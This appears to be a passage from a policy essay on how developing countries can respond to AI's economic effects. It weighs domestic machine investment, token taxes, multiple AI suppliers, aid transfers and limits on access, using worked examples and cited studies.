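If a fund did much better, the government would have a large income from foreign shares and would resemble a rentier state. Paying the returns directly to citizens, as Alaska does, would reduce this danger.

### Machines instead of shares

Latham-Proença rejects the share-buying plan, leaving everything to markets, and relying on money that workers abroad send home. He thinks poor countries should acquire as many AI-enhanced machines as they can, because "Whoever owns the robots gets rich". He intends this to prevent the long delays in his growth model.

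A self-driving tractor produces food in the country that bought it, and local mechanics can learn to repair it, whereas a share in a tractor company provides neither food nor repair skills. Tadepalli adds that a country can import machines quickly, while investment in education takes many years to produce results.

Tadepalli compares the options to the policies of East Asian governments, which made people save at very low interest rates so that companies could borrow cheaply. For the $100,000 robot loan in the earlier example, cutting the interest rate from 14 to 4 percent would lower the yearly payment from about $19,200 to $12,300. But savers, many of them poor, cover much of the difference. If they earn 2 percent while prices rise by 5 percent, their savings lose about 3 percent of their value each year.

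The main objection to governments investing in robots at home is that private investors could already do so. If those investors prefer American shares, they probably expect power cuts, bad roads or corrupt officials to make domestic robots unprofitable. A government that invests anyway has to believe that investors are wrong or that the country gains something they don't, such as skills and tax revenue. South Korea's experience suggests that such investment can succeed, but many state-owned factories around the world sit idle.

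It also matters who owns the machines. When countries grew by making clothes, much of the new income went to workers as wages. Tadepalli points out that when the income comes from machines, most people benefit only after governments redistribute it. If only the ruler's friends get cheap loans for robots, the policy could produce a small group of rich owners and a government with little reason to care about anyone else.

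### Taxing tokens

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a tax on AI use to make up for revenue that governments lose when AI replaces workers. The tax would be a percentage of what an AI company bills for tokens. If a customer's tokens cost $1 and the rate is 10 percent, the company pays 10 cents to the government of the country where the customer uses them. A country could therefore collect the tax without owning any AI.

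Cloud companies, which run models for AI developers, would check the number of tokens and report the tax due. They would first try to verify the count from outside the model. If that failed, they would charge a rate based on average use for that kind of model, and as a last resort they would inspect the model itself. Rates could vary by language, since the same sentence takes more tokens in some languages than in others.

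The weakness for poor countries is that cheap AI leaves little to tax. In the earlier example, foreign AI replaced workers who earned $100 million and paid $20 million in tax:

| Yearly spending on AI | Revenue from a 10% token tax | Rate needed to recover $20 million |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $1 million | 200% |
| $90 million | $9 million | 22% |

The tax works best when AI is expensive, which is also when the country gains least from AI. Even these figures are too high for the proposal as written, because Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumers, to avoid discouraging investment. The tax would apply to a student who used a chatbot for homework but not to a company that replaced its accountants with AI.

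A broader tax on consumption would raise more revenue. Many countries already have one, and some, including Kenya, apply it to digital services that foreign companies sell there. Since the proposed token tax is a percentage of the bill, a government could collect a very similar tax from invoices and use token counts only to catch companies that hide sales.

Irwin and colleagues consider several other objections, including the serious one that powerful countries could veto the tax. In 2025 Canada dropped a tax on large technology companies after the United States broke off trade talks over it, and most poor countries have less bargaining power than Canada. There is also no bill to tax when people run an open-weight model on their own computers.

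Governments can at least avoid giving companies a tax incentive to replace workers. The World Bank reports that American businesses pay less than 5 percent in tax on automation equipment and software, compared with about 25 percent on workers who do the same tasks. A poor country that copied this system would lose revenue and jobs without making AI any more useful.

### Several suppliers

Using several suppliers protects a country from a sudden loss of access and from a monopolist's prices. Suppose each of two suppliers has a 5 percent chance of cutting off access in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing both in the same year is 0.25 percent. If both suppliers answer to the same government, it could be close to 5 percent. The second supplier should therefore be in a different country from the first, or the buying country should keep an open-weight model as a backup.

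Developing countries have a growing choice of AI. Dhanani (2026), in *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary*, describes China, India and the Gulf states as expanding what they offer. African developers already choose models for practical reasons, which Munga (2026), in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, lists as affordability, access and agency. Munga argues that the United States has neglected the competition to spread AI while it races China to build the best models.

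Governments are large enough customers to demand good terms. In low- and middle-income countries, they buy about $5.4 trillion of goods and services a year, or 13 percent of GDP (Chia and Ohlenburg, 2026, *Helping LMICs Buy, Build, and Stimulate Quality AI Products and Services*). AI is still a small part of this spending. The World Bank recommends contracts that let a government move its data to another company and that tie payment to results. NYU DRI's *The Infrastructure of Intelligence Is the New Development Divide* argues that most countries should worry less about owning AI infrastructure and more about financing access on flexible terms.

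A backup system costs money even when nobody needs it. Staff have to test two systems, and the second may be worse. The World Bank warns that equipment from rival countries may not work together and may come with conflicting rules. It may be enough for a small ministry to keep backups only for hospitals, payments and tax collection, and accept the risk elsewhere.

None of this helps if the United States and China both restrict access, or if companies stop releasing open models. A government that has already downloaded a good model would keep it but fall further behind each year.

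### Money from rich countries

If AI rents collect in a few countries, the most direct response is for those countries to share them. Suppose AI companies earn $1 trillion a year in rents and governments give 5 percent of that to poorer countries. This would provide about $7 a year for each of the 6.8 billion people in low- and middle-income countries, or about $71 each if it went only to the poorest 700 million. That is a lot for someone who lives on a few hundred dollars a year.

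Giving the money to people instead of governments would avoid much of the risk that aid makes governments worse. Dennis Egger and colleagues (2022) studied a program that gave about $1,000 each to poor households in rural Kenya. Recipients spent the money at local businesses, which made neighbors who got nothing better off too. Prices hardly rose.

The plan depends on voters in rich countries, whose record on foreign aid is poor. Donor governments gave about 0.33 percent of their national income in aid in 2024, less than half the United Nations target. They may be more generous if AI makes their countries much richer, but they will also have their own unemployed workers to support. A poor country therefore can't base its plans on this money, though it can welcome any that comes.

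### Whether to restrict access

A government could also try to protect its people by limiting their access to AI. This would not reduce the harms from other countries' use of AI. The best argument for limiting access is that people may stop learning if they use AI.

The World Bank's examples give an idea of what a broad restriction would cost:

| Use of AI | Measured result |
|---|---|
| Weather forecasts for farmers in Telangana, India | Some farmers invested up to a third more, and others saved as much as $560 |
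| Screening for diabetic eye disease in Bangladesh | Nearly 40 percent more patients screened per day |
| Health advice by chatbot for mothers at 40 Kenyan facilities | Mothers knew more and sought care more often |
| Math tutoring by text message in Ghana | Nearly a year's extra learning in eight months |

Taking the tutor away from 100,000 Ghanaian pupils would save $500,000 but lose almost 100,000 school years of math learning. That would be a very bad trade even if the true benefit were a tenth as large. The Telangana figures, however, are the largest effects on some farmers, and better advice often does little for farmers who can't borrow to buy seed.

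A review of 9,762 studies of AI in health care found only 17 that measured its causal effects on front-line care in poor settings. Some tools have also failed. In Bangladesh, AI that used mobile phone data was worse than older methods at identifying poor households, so some families who needed cash could have missed out. The limited evidence and these failures are good reasons for governments to test each tool before relying on it, but they do little to justify keeping everyone from using AI.

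If the danger is that a country will run out of experts, paying to keep some of them costs less than banning AI. In the earlier example, Country C gained $500 million a year when AI replaced 10 million hours of expert work, the work of about 5,000 people, and the experts found other jobs. If the government pays to keep 500 of them in their old profession, checking AI's designs and training others, the country gives up about $50 million of that gain. Supporting 170 trainees at $20,000 each adds about $3 million. Banning AI would preserve all 5,000 jobs but cost almost ten times as much.

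Protection could be worth more if it helped a new industry learn, as the blockade of British yarn did for French spinners. But a ban on foreign AI would also deprive local software companies of their best tools. A government that wants a local AI industry can instead buy from it. For example, it could promise to pay for a medical assistant that works in the national language, and let hospitals use foreign models until that assistant is ready.

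Narrow limits on particular uses are easier to justify. The AI tutoring trials support keeping pupils from using chatbots that simply give answers, at least during practice. Colombia's Constitutional Court has ruled that AI cannot replace a judge's own judgment, and Senegal's data protection agency has blocked an employer from monitoring staff with facial recognition.

The case for limiting access to AI is clearest for surveillance, because cheap surveillance can remove a ruler's political reason to treat people well. The World Bank reports that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import surveillance technology after unrest. The governments most likely to misuse it are unlikely to ban it themselves, so the countries that produce it would have to refuse to sell it to them. Those countries could still provide other uses of AI, such as weather forecasts for farmers.
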